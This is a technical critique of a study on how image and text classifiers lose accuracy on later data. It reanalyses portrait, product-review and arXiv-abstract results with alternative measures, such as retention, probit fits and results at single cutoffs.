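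The far end of the curves is weak evidence for this conclusion because the set of models changes along the curve. All 104 cutoffs contribute to the score at a gap of zero, but only one contributes at the longest gap, a model trained on portraits from 1905 and tested on portraits from 2013. Any gap of 84 periods or more starts from a cutoff before 1930, so the models at those gaps were trained on at most about 500 portraits. Such models may never have learned the task well, in which case their scores had little room to fall. A better test would score the same well-trained models at every gap.

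Distance in years is also an imperfect measure of how much portraits have changed. In Wild-Time, models trained on portraits up to 1970 did better on those from about 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. Some styles may have come back, or the 1981–1986 portraits may be harder to classify. A forgetting curve averages over many cutoffs, so it can fall smoothly even if the accuracy of individual models drops and then recovers.

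Some of the drop at the start of the curve could come from a change of school or photographer rather than from changing fashions. Holzinger and Colletti split the portraits within each year, so classmates from the same yearbook can be in both the training and the test data. Their portraits may share a photographer, lighting setup and scanner. A model can use these similarities at a gap of zero, but they are less likely to help with later yearbooks.

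To avoid this problem when training a network to estimate the date of a portrait, Ginosar and colleagues kept training and test portraits from the same school at least ten years apart. Doing the same here would make the in-distribution score in the drift matrix a fairer baseline, especially if CNNs are better than MLPs at detecting fine traces of printing and scanning.

### The explanation: sharp cues date fastest

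Holzinger and Colletti attribute the ranking to the cues each architecture finds. Convolution helps a CNN find the details that best separate men from women in a given period, so its accuracy starts high.

On their account, those details are also the most specific to the training years, so they are the first to stop being useful when hairstyles, clothing and image quality change, and the CNN loses the most accuracy. An MLP makes a cruder distinction that depends less on any one period. The frozen encoders rely on coarser features learned from other images, which are less accurate at first but change more slowly. Holzinger and Colletti compare the CNN's problem to overfitting, except that the network fits a period too closely rather than a particular set of examples.

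For instance, a small curl beside the forehead might identify women almost perfectly in the training years, while the outline of the hair is a weaker guide. A CNN might rely on the curl and an MLP on the outline. When the curl goes out of fashion, the CNN loses its cue, but the MLP can still use the outline, provided that the outline changes more slowly.

There is independent evidence that networks can pick up period details from these portraits. Ginosar and colleagues trained a CNN to date portraits of women to one of 83 possible years. Its predictions were exactly right 11.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% for random guessing, and its median error was four years. With the pretrained features frozen and only the last layer trained, accuracy fell to 6.2% and the median error rose to six years. This fits the idea that frozen features are less closely tied to a period, although they still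 contained a good deal of information about dates. These results do not show that a network trained to classify sex relies on the same details.

The scores only partly support the explanation. The most accurate networks lost the most accuracy, as it predicts. But if the CNN's spatial bias were the cause, a CNN should lose more than an MLP that starts out equally accurate. In the closest pair in the table, CNN-S started at 87.0% and lost 12.3 points, while MLP-M started at 85.7% and lost 12.7. This comparison gives no sign that convolution causes an extra loss of accuracy, but one pair with different parameter counts is not conclusive.

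The explanation also predicts that architectures with a weaker spatial bias will decay more slowly. But among the medium and large networks, the MLPs, which have no spatial bias, lost more accuracy than the Transformers, which have a weak one. Starting accuracy predicts the decays better than strength of bias does. This fits a weaker version of the explanation, in which any network that learns the training period well picks up cues that later go out of date. Convolution would then matter because it helps a network learn those cues with fewer parameters.

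The pattern is less clear among the frozen encoders. ConvNeXt-S, a convolutional network, started 7.6 points above a frozen vision Transformer that had also learned from labelled photographs, but it lost 9.2 points compared with the Transformer's 10.4. The convolutional encoder therefore did not decay faster in this pair. Pretraining could account for the difference, since the two encoders had learned from different collections of photographs.

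### What the saliency maps add

To see which parts of a portrait the networks used, Holzinger and Colletti made gradient saliency maps, a method from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Such a map shows how strongly a network's score for a class responds to a tiny change in each pixel. If F is the score, then:

saliency of a pixel = |∂F/∂(pixel)|

For example, if an image has three pixels a, b and c, and a network's score is 3a − b, the pixels' saliencies are 3, 1 and 0. Pixel a has the strongest effect on the score and c has none. Because the formula drops the sign, the map does not show that brightening a raises the score while brightening b lowers it.

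The researchers made maps for CNN-L, ResNet-S and MLP-L, each trained once on portraits up to 1950 and once on those up to 1970. They averaged each map over a selection of portraits from a later year. The CNN's map was scattered over the cheeks and mouth with the 1950 cutoff, but had two compact bright spots at the eyes with the 1970 cutoff. The ResNet's map changed in the same direction but stayed more spread out over the centre of the face. The MLP's map covered the whole frame, including the background, at both cutoffs.

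Holzinger and Colletti see these maps as support for their explanation, since the convolutional networks concentrate on precise details and the MLP does not. The maps suggest that the networks respond to different parts of the image, but they do not show that the CNN's details go out of date faster. The brightest spots in the later map are at the eyes, whereas the explanation refers to hairstyles, clothing and image quality. Glasses and make-up change with fashion, but the shape of the eyes and brows may be a fairly stable cue. The CNN's map also moved away from the mouth, so the network may even have become less dependent on smiles, which changed considerably over the century.

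The two cutoffs also differ in the amount of training data. According to Wild-Time's counts, about 7,900 of the portraits date from before 1950 and about 16,500 from before 1970. The CNN's map may have become sharper because the network had about twice as many examples. Training on equal numbers of portraits at both cutoffs would separate the effect of the number of portraits from the effect of their dates.

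A pixel that is bright in a gradient map is not necessarily important, either. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this on MLPs and ResNets by ranking each image's pixels by gradient, then training new networks on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. If the gradients marked the useful pixels, the networks trained on the highest-ranked ones should have been more accurate. They were for MLPs on one set of digit images, but the researchers found serious violations in other cases.

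Shah and colleagues then built images in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image had a digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other, with the positions chosen at random. The gradients of ordinary MLPs and ResNets highlighted both halves. Shah and colleagues attribute this to "feature leakage", in which a gradient map highlights places that matter in other images from the dataset. They also proved that feature leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task for MLPs with one very wide hidden layer.

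Feature leakage could affect the portrait maps. Long hair or a wide hairstyle may fill part of the frame in some portraits but not in others. An MLP's map could highlight that area in every portrait, even where it contains only background. A diffuse map is therefore not good evidence that the MLP relies on coarse or stable cues.

Maps from different architectures are also hard to compare. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods of making such maps on CNNs and several types of vision Transformer. The quality of the maps depended strongly on the architecture, and the methods' rankings on CNNs did not reliably carry over to Transformers. Some of the difference between two architectures' maps may therefore come from how the method behaves on each one. The portrait study shows no maps for its vision Transformers or frozen encoders, so its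 account of their coarser features is based on the accuracy scores.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) warned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* against judging maps by eye, after finding that some methods gave results that did not depend on the model or its training data. Shah and colleagues report that plain gradients, the kind used for the portraits, pass such basic checks. The portrait maps therefore probably reflect something about the trained networks, but they do not identify the cues responsible for the decay.

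Holzinger and Colletti leave the search for those cues to future work. A direct test would cover the eyes, hair or clothing in the portraits and measure how much accuracy each network loses on its training year and on later years. If the explanation is right, covering the details the CNN relies on most should sharply reduce its accuracy on portraits from its training year, but much less on portraits from decades later, when those details are no longer reliable.

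## Does the portrait result survive other measures?

The ranking of the portrait models depends heavily on measuring decay in percentage points. Holzinger and Colletti published each model's future accuracy and decay, and detailed results for four training cutoffs, which is enough to try other measures. The retention scores, probit values, fitted lines and matched comparisons below are new calculations from their tables, not results they reported.

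On most of these measures, the convolutional networks hold up at least as well as the MLPs, and most of the frozen encoders do worse than both.

### Accuracy above chance

MLP-S, the smallest MLP, started at 69.4%, so it could fall only 19.4 points before reaching the 50% expected from random guessing. CNN-L, the largest CNN, started at 92.7% and could fall 42.7 points.

Above-chance retention is the share of this advantage that a model keeps on future data:

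above-chance retention = (future accuracy − 50) / (in-distribution accuracy − 50)

For CNN-L, this is (79.0 − 50)/(92.7 − 50) = 29.0/42.7, or 68%. For MLP-S, it is (62.3 − 50)/(69.4 − 50) = 12.3/19.4, or 63%. The CNN lost almost twice as many points as the MLP but kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy above 50%.

| Model | Points above chance, in-distribution | Points above chance, future | Decay in points | Retention |
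|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | 29.8 | 20.6 | 9.2 | 69% |
| CNN-L | 42.7 | 29.0 | 13.7 | 68% |
| MLP-S | 19.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 63% |
| ViT-L | 18.3 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 56% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 15.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

Ranking the models by retention largely reverses the original order. MLP-S, DINOv3-S and ViT-L had the three smallest decays of the 21 models, but rank 10th, last and 18th on retention. The six CNNs and ResNets trained on the portraits kept 65–68% of their advantage, the MLPs 63–65% and the vision Transformers 56–61%. Apart from ConvNeXt-S, the frozen encoders kept 50–61%.

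The gap between the CNNs and the MLPs is small, and without results for each random seed it is hard to tell whether the difference is due to chance. The gap between these networks and most of the frozen encoders is larger.

The 50% baseline is approximate. Women make up 53.4% of the portraits that Ginosar and colleagues collected, so a model that always answered "female" would score slightly above 50%. With 53.4% as the baseline, CNN-L keeps 65% of its advantage and MLP-S keeps 56%, so the correction favours the CNN.

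### The probit test

Retention does not put weak and strong models on completely equal terms either. If drift shrinks every model's probit score by the same proportion, the stronger models keep a larger share of their advantage over chance. Miller and colleagues recommend a test that avoids this problem, which is to put both accuracies on the probit scale and check whether the models lie on one line.

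| Model | In-distribution accuracy, probit scale | Future accuracy, probit scale |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-L | 1.45 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-L | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| MLP-S | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| ViT-L | 0.48 | 0.26 |

These four points lie close to a single line. A line fitted to all 21 models has a slope of 0.58, passes almost exactly through zero, and has an R² of 0.985, so a model's future probit score is usually a little over half its present one, whatever its architecture.

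The line predicts a loss of 8.2 points for a model starting at 69.4% and 13.0 points for one starting at 92.7%. Starting accuracy therefore accounts for 4.8 of the 6.6 points that separate the decays of MLP-S and CNN-L. The other 1.8 points favour the MLP, which lost 1.1 points less than predicted, while CNN-L lost 0.7 more. ConvNeXt-S departs most from the line, losing 2.4 points less than predicted.

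A line through the ordinary percentages fits even better than the probit line, with an R² of 0.992, and reduces the unexplained difference between MLP-S and CNN-L to 1.2 points. The good probit fit is therefore not evidence that drift works by shrinking probit scores. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) similarly found that, for models that classify everyday photographs, trends that look linear on the probit scale can arise under quite general conditions, so a close fit may be a coincidence.

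In Holzinger and Colletti's portrait results, in-distribution accuracy predicts future accuracy very well and accounts for about 92% of the variation in decay between the 21 models. These results suggest that in-distribution accuracy does predict temporal robustness, although Holzinger and Colletti conclude that it does not.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for other kinds of shift. The researchers tested 204 image classifiers on new collections of photographs and video frames rather than on images from later years. Changing the architecture did not make a model much more robust than its accuracy on the standard test predicted.

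### How averaging can create the same pattern

Each point on the line is an average over up to 104 training cutoffs, and the earliest cutoffs have very few portraits. This can produce a straight line, and a larger decay for stronger models, even if no model gets worse over time.

Suppose that every model trained on portraits up to 1930 or later keeps the same accuracy forever, while every model trained only on earlier portraits guesses at random. Since the cutoffs before 1930 make up about 20% of the in-distribution score but about 35% of the future score, two models would score as follows:

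| True accuracy after 1930 | In-distribution score | Future score | Apparent decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86.0% | 0.65 × 95 + 0.35 × 50 = 79.3% | 6.7 points |
| 70% | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66.0% | 0.65 × 70 + 0.35 × 50 = 63.0% | 3.0 points |

The stronger model appears to decay more than twice as fast, although neither model has lost any accuracy. Both have a retention of 81%, and any other model would fall on the same line in a plot of ordinary percentages.

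The real results are less extreme, but those for the earliest cutoff are close to this example. Models trained on portraits from 1905 averaged between 44.7% and 50.7% on later years, so they had learned essentially nothing.

The test set for 1905 itself was tiny. Each model's score on that year is an average over five random seeds, and all 21 scores are multiples of 10%. This fits a test set of two portraits, since five runs would make ten predictions. Ten test portraits would have allowed scores such as 52% or 54%. If 30% of the year's portraits were held out, about five were left for training.

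Averages can also hide differences between the cutoffs, just as pooling test images hid reversals in the study by Salaudeen and colleagues, so the cutoffs are worth looking at separately.

### Results at single cutoffs

Holzinger and Colletti published detailed results for cutoffs in 1905, 1944, 1978 and 2012. The table shows the average for each family at the last three cutoffs.

| Family | Future accuracy, 1944 cutoff | Decay | Future accuracy, 1978 cutoff | Decay | Future accuracy, 2012 cutoff | Decay |
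|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 80.3% | 16.7 | 87.1% | −5.3 | 96.4% | −6.4 |
| ResNet | 82.0% | 16.2 | 88.0% | −1.4 | 96.6% | −7.1 |
| MLP | 70.0% | 12.4 | 79.0% | −4.8 | 86.6% | −5.3 |
| Vision Transformer | 70.7% | 20.3 | 73.7% | −5.9 | 83.5% | −8.4 |
| Frozen encoder | 67.2% | 21.4 | 70.6% | −4.4 | 85.4% | −6.1 |

The 1944 cutoff is the most informative. The models had about 4,000 training portraits, going by the portrait counts in *Wild-Time*, and most of the century's changes in fashion were still to come. The frozen encoders lost the most accuracy, at 21.4 points, followed by the vision Transformers at 20.3, while the CNNs lost 16.7. This contradicts the conclusion that frozen encoders drift more slowly than networks trained on the portraits.

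The 1944 results also make it possible to compare models that started out about equally accurate. Five models scored between 92.6% and 95.0% on portraits from that year:

| Model | Accuracy on 1944 | Future accuracy | Decay in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-S | 95.0% | 79.1% | 15.9 |
| CLIP-B32 (frozen) | 94.3% | 69.9% | 24.5 |
| MLP-M | 93.4% | 77.6% | 15.9 |
| EVA02-B (frozen) | 93.1% | 67.9% | 25.2 |
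| ViT-M | 92.6% | 71.4% | 21.2 |

The CNN and the MLP lost the same amount of accuracy, so there is again no sign that convolution adds to the loss. ViT-M lost about five points more than either, even though self-attention makes weaker assumptions about images than convolution does. One possible reason is that 4,000 portraits are too few for a Transformer to learn features that stay useful over time.

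CLIP-B32 and EVA02-B, which lost the most, are both frozen Transformers, so either the architecture or the pretraining could be responsible. The frozen convolutional encoders do not settle which. ConvNeXt-S fell from 96.3% to 78.5%, a loss of 17.8 points, which is close to CNN-L's 16.8 from a similar start. But ResNet50-IN scored only 80.2% on 1944 and kept just 49% of its advantage over chance, so convolution is not enough to make a frozen encoder robust.

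At this cutoff, the models no longer lie close to one line. The R² on the probit scale is 0.85, compared with 0.985 for the averages over all cutoffs. The medium and large MLPs are four to six points above the line, while CLIP-B32 and EVA02-B are about five points below it. Groups of models do differ in a way that the averages didn't show, but it isn't the difference that Holzinger and Colletti describe.

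If 1944 was a typical year for the early 1940s, about 140 portraits were held out, and a score near 93% would have a standard error of about two points. CNN-S and MLP-M could therefore differ slightly despite their equal losses, but the frozen Transformers' additional loss of nine points is too large to attribute to chance in the test set.

Another dataset gives reason to doubt that pretraining protects frozen encoders from drift. *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data* (2025) trained output layers on features from pretrained networks, including a version of DINOv2, using images from one period, then tested them on images from other periods. Accuracy fell even with this strong encoder, and usually fell further when the periods were further apart. The changes were largest for human-made objects and smallest for natural categories such as animal species. The clothes and hairstyles in the portraits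 are human-made too, so frozen features may hold up less well on portraits than on many other kinds of image.

### When later portraits are easier

At the other two cutoffs, decay is negative for most of the 21 models (18 at the 1978 cutoff and 19 at the 2012 cutoff), which means that they did better on later years than on the year they had just trained on. CNN-L, for example, scored 85.9% on 1978 and averaged 91.4% on later years.

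The models were trained on portraits from 1978 but none from later years, so the most likely explanation is that the later portraits were easier to classify. A positive or negative decay can therefore reflect how hard the cutoff year's portraits are to classify as much as how robust the model is.

The 2012 results provide very little evidence about long-term drift because 2013 is the only later year. The 2012 test set was also small. All 21 scores are consistent with 38 held-out portraits, so one more mistake would lower a run's accuracy by 2.6 points. Ginosar and colleagues had more than 50 portraits of women per year only for 1928–2010.

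Iovine and colleagues proposed a temporal adaptation score that allows for changes in difficulty by dividing an old model's average accuracy on later years by that of models newly trained for those years. In one of their experiments on the portraits, accuracy around 1970 was about 99% in-distribution but 77% on later years. The temporal adaptation score was close to 90%, which implies that newly trained models averaged about 86% on the same years. Of the 22-point drop, roughly 13 points came from harder portraits and nine from the model being out of date.

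This measure has the opposite weakness to raw decay, because lucky guesses raise a model's score. A coin toss would score 50/86, or 58%. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives 27/36, so the old model kept about 75% of a new model's advantage over chance.

Iovine and colleagues mainly compared training methods, so their results don't provide a ranking of architectures. Holzinger and Colletti's drift matrices would allow one, because the diagonal gives the accuracy of a newly trained model for each year, but the summary tables omit most of those values.

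### One small MLP

MLPs appear steady on average because MLP-S decayed much less than the two larger MLPs, which decayed about as much as the small CNN. At the 1944 cutoff, decay was 15.9 points for MLP-M, 13.3 for MLP-L and 7.9 for MLP-S, an average of 12.4.

MLP-S seems to have learned the task poorly at every cutoff. After training on portraits up to 1944, it scored 65.8% on that year, while the next-weakest model scored 80.2%. It still scored only 67.9% with the 1978 cutoff and 70.0% with the 2012 cutoff, despite having several times as many portraits to learn from. The larger MLPs also lack spatial assumptions but did much better with the same data, so the weakness is not typical of MLPs.

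MLP-S also loses its advantage when the measure accounts for its low initial accuracy. At the 1944 cutoff, it kept 50% of its accuracy above chance. MLP-M and MLP-L kept 64% and 65%, almost the same as the three CNNs (64–65%). The ResNets kept slightly more, at 65–68%. MLP-S, a very small network, therefore differs from the others far more clearly than MLPs do in general.

The published averages do not show whether all five runs of MLP-S were equally weak. If two runs reached 90% and three stayed at chance (50%), their average would be 66%, close to the 65.8% observed. This mixture would put the model about 1.6 points above the probit line, even if the two successful runs lay exactly on it. That could account for the small effective robustness MLP-S appears to have, but checking this would require the accuracy of each run.

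MLP-S is much weaker than a CNN of the same size, so a fairer test of inductive bias would be to train MLPs of several widths between MLP-S and MLP-M and compare each with a CNN that has reached the same accuracy on the cutoff year.

### What remains of the original claim

One could reasonably reply that users notice the number of points lost, not retention or distance from a line. Someone who chose CNN-L for its initial accuracy would see its error rate almost triple, from 7.3% to 21.0%. With MLP-S, the error rate would rise by about a quarter, from 30.6% to 37.7%. If an organisation had hired just enough people to correct the model's early mistakes, the CNN would cause more disruption.

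Still, the CNN would make far fewer mistakes in both periods. For this reason, Taori and colleagues recommend also checking what they call relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data when one model replaces another. Replacing CNN-L with MLP-S would gain 1.8 points of effective robustness but lose 16.7 points of accuracy on future portraits.

Taori and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels. On one set of video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But for the ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on the difficult frames by an average of 8.5 points.

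CNNs lead on future portraits at some individual cutoffs as well as on average across all cutoffs. The model with the highest future accuracy was a ResNet at the 1944 cutoff and a CNN at the 1978 and 2012 cutoffs. But a high average does not guarantee good performance in any particular year. In *Wild-Time*, ordinary training gave 63.1% accuracy in the worst year after 1970, about 16 points below the average for those years.

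The portraits therefore support the narrower claim that networks that fit their training period better tend to lose more percentage points of accuracy, so their initial scores overstate their later accuracy by more. The portraits don't provide good evidence that convolution itself speeds up decay, and the results for 1944 count against the idea that frozen encoders are steadier.

Holzinger and Colletti have released the drift matrix for every run, so a stricter comparison would not require training new models. It could leave out the cutoffs before 1930, test every model on the same later years, and compare the MLPs and CNNs at matched accuracy for each remaining cutoff.

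## Product reviews and paper abstracts: word order, recurrence and attention

Holzinger and Colletti also compared architectures on Amazon reviews, where a model predicts the star rating, and on abstracts of scientific papers, where it predicts the subject. These networks all start from the same pretrained word vectors, so they differ mainly in how they combine words.

Recurrent networks lost the most performance on later product reviews. This result holds on several measures, unlike the one for portraits, but much of the difference comes from models trained only on the earliest reviews. All the architectures lost about the same amount on later paper abstracts.

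### Four ways to read the same vectors

The word vectors come from RoBERTa, a Transformer with about 125 million parameters that learned to fill in missing words in a large collection of text. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into 768 numbers. Holzinger and Colletti kept RoBERTa frozen and trained small networks, known as heads, on its output:

- Feed-forward heads (FFN) average all the vectors in a text and pass the result to a small MLP.
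- Convolutional heads (TextCNN) slide filters along the text, each covering a few neighbouring words.
- Recurrent heads read the text word by word in both directions. One is a GRU and two are LSTMs, which are both common gated designs. The largest also has an attention layer.
- Transformer heads (TX) apply self-attention and add a position code to each vector.

Each family has small, medium and large versions, with roughly 90,000, 500,000 and 2 million trainable parameters. The researchers used a shared text encoder because each time period had too few examples to train one from scratch.

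This setup controls for vocabulary and pretraining, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of word order. "Not good, just cheap" and "good, not just cheap" contain the same words, so averaging one fixed vector per word would give the same result for both. But RoBERTa's vector for "good" depends on the words around it, so the two averages differ and even the feed-forward head gets some information about order. The experiments therefore show what each head adds to a Transformer, and complete networks trained from scratch might differ more.

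### Star ratings

The reviews cover seven product categories from 2014 to 2023. Holzinger and Colletti sampled 300,000 of them, divided the decade into 20 half-years and built a drift matrix as they had for the portraits, this time with three random seeds.

Most reviews give five stars, so a model could get a low average error by always predicting a high rating. The researchers therefore calculated the mean squared error separately for each star rating and averaged the results. If 90 reviews give five stars and 10 give one star, a model that always predicts five has an ordinary mean squared error of (90 × 0 + 10 × 16)/100 = 1.6, but a balanced error of (0 + 16)/2 = 8. When all five ratings are present, always predicting three stars gives a balanced error of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. Balancing also largely removes the effect of label shift, because a change in the share of five-star reviews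 does not by itself change the error for any rating.

The table shows some of the 19 models. The relative increases and the other measures below are new calculations from the published results.

| Model | Trainable parameters | In-distribution error | Future error | Decay | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-M (recurrent) | 536,000 | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 | 18% |
| BiGRU-S (recurrent) | 99,000 | 0.681 | 0.797 | 0.116 | 17% |
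| TextCNN-S | 88,000 | 0.746 | 0.860 | 0.114 | 15% |
| BiLSTM-Attn-L (recurrent) | 2.2 million | 0.713 | 0.819 | 0.106 | 15% |
| TX-M | 493,000 | 0.709 | 0.801 | 0.092 | 13% |
| TX-S | 83,000 | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 | 13% |
| TextCNN-L | 1.9 million | 0.793 | 0.871 | 0.078 | 10% |
| FFN-S | 99,000 | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 | 10% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (frozen encoder) | 769 | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 | 5% |

The recurrent head had the largest decay at each of the three sizes, so the number of parameters does not explain the result. The recurrent heads also lost the most relative to their starting error. On future reviews, they kept 90–92% of their advantage over always guessing three stars, while the Transformer heads kept about 93% and the feed-forward heads 93–94%.

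In-distribution error still predicts future error well. A straight line fitted to all 19 models has an R² of 0.97. But the three recurrent heads all had future errors 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the line predicts.

Holzinger and Colletti's explanation is similar to the one they gave for the portraits. They say that recurrent and Transformer heads capture how words combine into an opinion, and that those combinations go out of date first.

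This explanation doesn't account for the difference between the recurrent and Transformer heads. TX-S started with almost the same error as BiGRU-S but lost 0.026 less. The explanation doesn't fit the convolutional heads very well either. The medium and large versions fitted the reviews less closely than any feed-forward head, even though convolutional heads assume that neighbouring words belong together. The smallest TextCNN also lost the most of the three TextCNNs, whereas the smallest CNN lost the least on the portraits.

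### A reversal at the earliest cutoff

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the ranking eventually reverses, so the models that fitted the reviews most closely end up among the least accurate. Their results at individual cutoffs support this for recurrent heads trained up to mid-2014, but not for those trained up to mid-2020.

| Head | Error in first half of 2014 | Future error | Error in first half of 2017 | Future error | Error in first half of 2020 | Future error |
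|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-M | 0.850 | 1.127 | 0.681 | 0.828 | 0.614 | 0.706 |
| BiGRU-S | 0.790 | 1.073 | 0.644 | 0.765 | 0.627 | 0.715 |
| TX-S | 0.868 | 0.987 | 0.625 | 0.748 | 0.637 | 0.721 |
| TX-M | 0.748 | 0.933 | 0.701 | 0.785 | 0.675 | 0.751 |
| FFN-S | 0.907 | 1.023 | 0.723 | 0.812 | 0.729 | 0.795 |

At the 2014 cutoff, BiLSTM-M and BiGRU-S started with lower errors than FFN-S but had higher errors on later reviews. At the 2017 cutoff, BiGRU-S ranked second on future error and BiLSTM-M ranked tenth. At the 2020 cutoff, the two models had the lowest future errors of all 19 models.

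Even in 2014, models that fit closely did not always do poorly later. TX-M had the lowest error of any model on that half-year and also the lowest future error. BiLSTM-Attn-L fit the training period least closely and was one of the worst of the 12 trained heads on later reviews.

The gap in error increase between BiGRU-S and TX-S also nearly disappears at later cutoffs. Their errors rose by 0.121 and 0.123, respectively, after the 2017 cutoff, and by 0.088 and 0.084 after the 2020 cutoff. The overall averages don't show this because the five earliest cutoffs account for 45% of the future scores but only 25% of the in-distribution scores.

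The recurrent heads may have done poorly at the 2014 cutoff for at least two reasons. One is the long temporal gap. The later half-years are on average five years after the 2014 cutoff but only two years after the 2020 cutoff, so a reversal might still appear if the 2020 models were tested on later years. Another is a lack of training data. If the sample is spread evenly over time, the 2014 cutoff leaves about 10,500 training reviews and the 2020 cutoff about 136,500. Training the heads on an equally small sample from 2020 would help separate the two explanations.

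*Building for Tomorrow*, an earlier study by Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), provides some evidence against a general weakness of recurrent networks. They trained a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU with attention, each on one year of data at a time, and tested them on all the other years. The three datasets were tweets about gender equality, tweets labelled by sentiment, and Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018. Within each dataset, every year had the same number of examples and the same balance of labels.

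The scores of the three architectures fell by similar amounts, and the choice of pretrained word vectors mattered more than the architecture. The model that scored best on its training year usually scored best on later years too. On the book reviews, with 19,650 training examples per year, scores on later years stayed level or rose slightly. That task was easier, since the models only had to separate one-star from five-star reviews, but the result still shows that a recurrent network trained on one year of reviews can remain accurate for a long time.

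### Subjects of scientific papers

For the second experiment, Holzinger and Colletti used the titles and abstracts of scientific papers submitted to the online archive arXiv between 2000 and 2025. The models assigned each paper to one or more of seven subjects: machine learning, computer vision, artificial intelligence, quantum physics, gravitation and two branches of particle physics.

The score is macro AUC, the chance that a model ranks a paper on a given subject above a paper on something else, averaged equally over the seven subjects.

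| Family | In-distribution AUC | Future AUC | Decay in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 97.3–97.6% | 93.9–94.9% | 2.7–3.4 |
| TextCNN | 97.9% | 94.5–95.2% | 2.7–3.4 |
| Recurrent | 97.9–98.1% | 94.7–95.2% | 2.9–3.2 |
| Transformer | 97.8–98.0% | 94.7–95.1% | 2.8–3.1 |

The average decay was between 2.9 and 3.1 points in every family. Decay varied more by size, with the small feed-forward and convolutional heads losing 3.4 points and the large ones 2.7.

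Holzinger and Colletti suggest that RoBERTa's vectors already contain a paper's topic, so no head can extract much more than the others. A head that gains no advantage from features specific to the training years cannot lose that advantage on later papers. A single output layer on RoBERTa reached 95.9% in-distribution, which supports the first part of this explanation.

They also argue that drift could do little harm because RoBERTa had already learned the vocabulary in pretraining. That seems too strong. BiLSTM-M's AUC fell from 98.1% to 95.2%, so the chance of ranking two papers in the wrong order rose from 1.9% to 4.8%. This error rate more than doubled for every trained head.

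Part of this increase may come from a change in the mix of papers. Suppose a model ranks artificial intelligence papers above physics papers 99% of the time, but above machine learning papers only 80% of the time. If 95% of the other papers are about physics and the rest are about machine learning, its AUC for artificial intelligence is 98%. If the split is even, the AUC falls to 89.5%, even though the model distinguishes each pair of subjects as well as before. Machine learning has grown enormously on arXiv since 2000, and this change would affect every architecture.

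The results for individual training cutoffs also suggest that recent papers are harder to classify. BiLSTM-M scored 98.8% on papers from 2016 when trained up to 2016, but 96.5% on papers from 2024 when trained up to 2024. Both models were up to date, so age cannot explain the lower score. A shared increase in difficulty could account for much of the decline in scores on the abstracts, so the similar decays are weak evidence that all architectures age at the same rate.

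### DeBERTa-v3: first on reviews, nearly last on abstracts

As with the portraits, Holzinger and Colletti tested frozen encoders, and DeBERTa-v3 best illustrates their conclusion that such encoders drift more slowly. Its error on the reviews rose by 0.043, the smallest increase of any model. On the abstracts, however, it lost 6.5 points, more than any model except ELECTRA, which lost 7.3.

DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA were pretrained to detect words that another network had replaced, rather than to fill in missing words as RoBERTa was. This training may have left less topic information in the output the researchers used, but the experiment doesn't test that. All the frozen encoders are Transformers, so the large differences between them must come from something more specific than the architecture family, such as pretraining.

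The contrast between frozen and trained models is also less clear for text than for images, because the trained heads use a frozen encoder too. On the reviews, RoBERTa with a simple output layer lost 0.088, while FFN-S, which uses the same encoder but has over a hundred times as many trainable parameters, lost 0.075. Training a larger head improved accuracy here without making the model less stable.

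### When the encoder has read later text

RoBERTa's pretraining text runs to February 2019, according to *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024). Even if the head is trained only on reviews up to 2014, the encoder may therefore have learned words and phrases that became common later. This problem, known as look-ahead, could make a model seem more robust than it would have been in 2014.

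Look-ahead affects a larger share of the tests on abstracts than on reviews. For the reviews, 45 of the 190 combinations of a cutoff and a later half-year test a period that ended before RoBERTa's data did. For the abstracts, more than half do (171 of 325).

The heads all share the same encoder, so look-ahead does not obviously favour one of them. Cutoffs after February 2019 provide a more direct check. At the 2020 cutoff for the reviews, the average decay was 0.094 for the recurrent heads, 0.090 for TextCNN, 0.080 for the Transformers and 0.073 for the feed-forward heads. Look-ahead therefore cannot be the only reason recurrent heads lose more than feed-forward ones. The gap between these two groups was larger at the 2017 cutoff, where the recurrent heads lost 0.134 and the feed-forward heads 0.087, but the 2020 models were also tested on fewer later years.

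For the abstracts, 2024 is the only published cutoff that falls after the end of RoBERTa's data. Every trained head lost 0.1 to 0.3 points on the only year after that cutoff, but a single year provides little evidence about long-term drift.

Comparisons between frozen encoders are harder to interpret. ModernBERT, released in 2024, had the smallest decay on the abstracts and the second smallest on the reviews. That could reflect a more stable design or more recent pretraining text.

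Two studies suggest that later pretraining text has a fairly small effect on tasks like these. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) pretrained four 1.5-billion-parameter Transformers on web text up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned each on labelled examples from particular years and tested it on examples from other years. A one-year mismatch between the labelled examples and the test data lowered scores by an average of 2.8 points, while one in pretraining lowered them by 0.4. The effect of a pretraining mismatch could be larger in a frozen encoder, since later training cannot adjust its weights.

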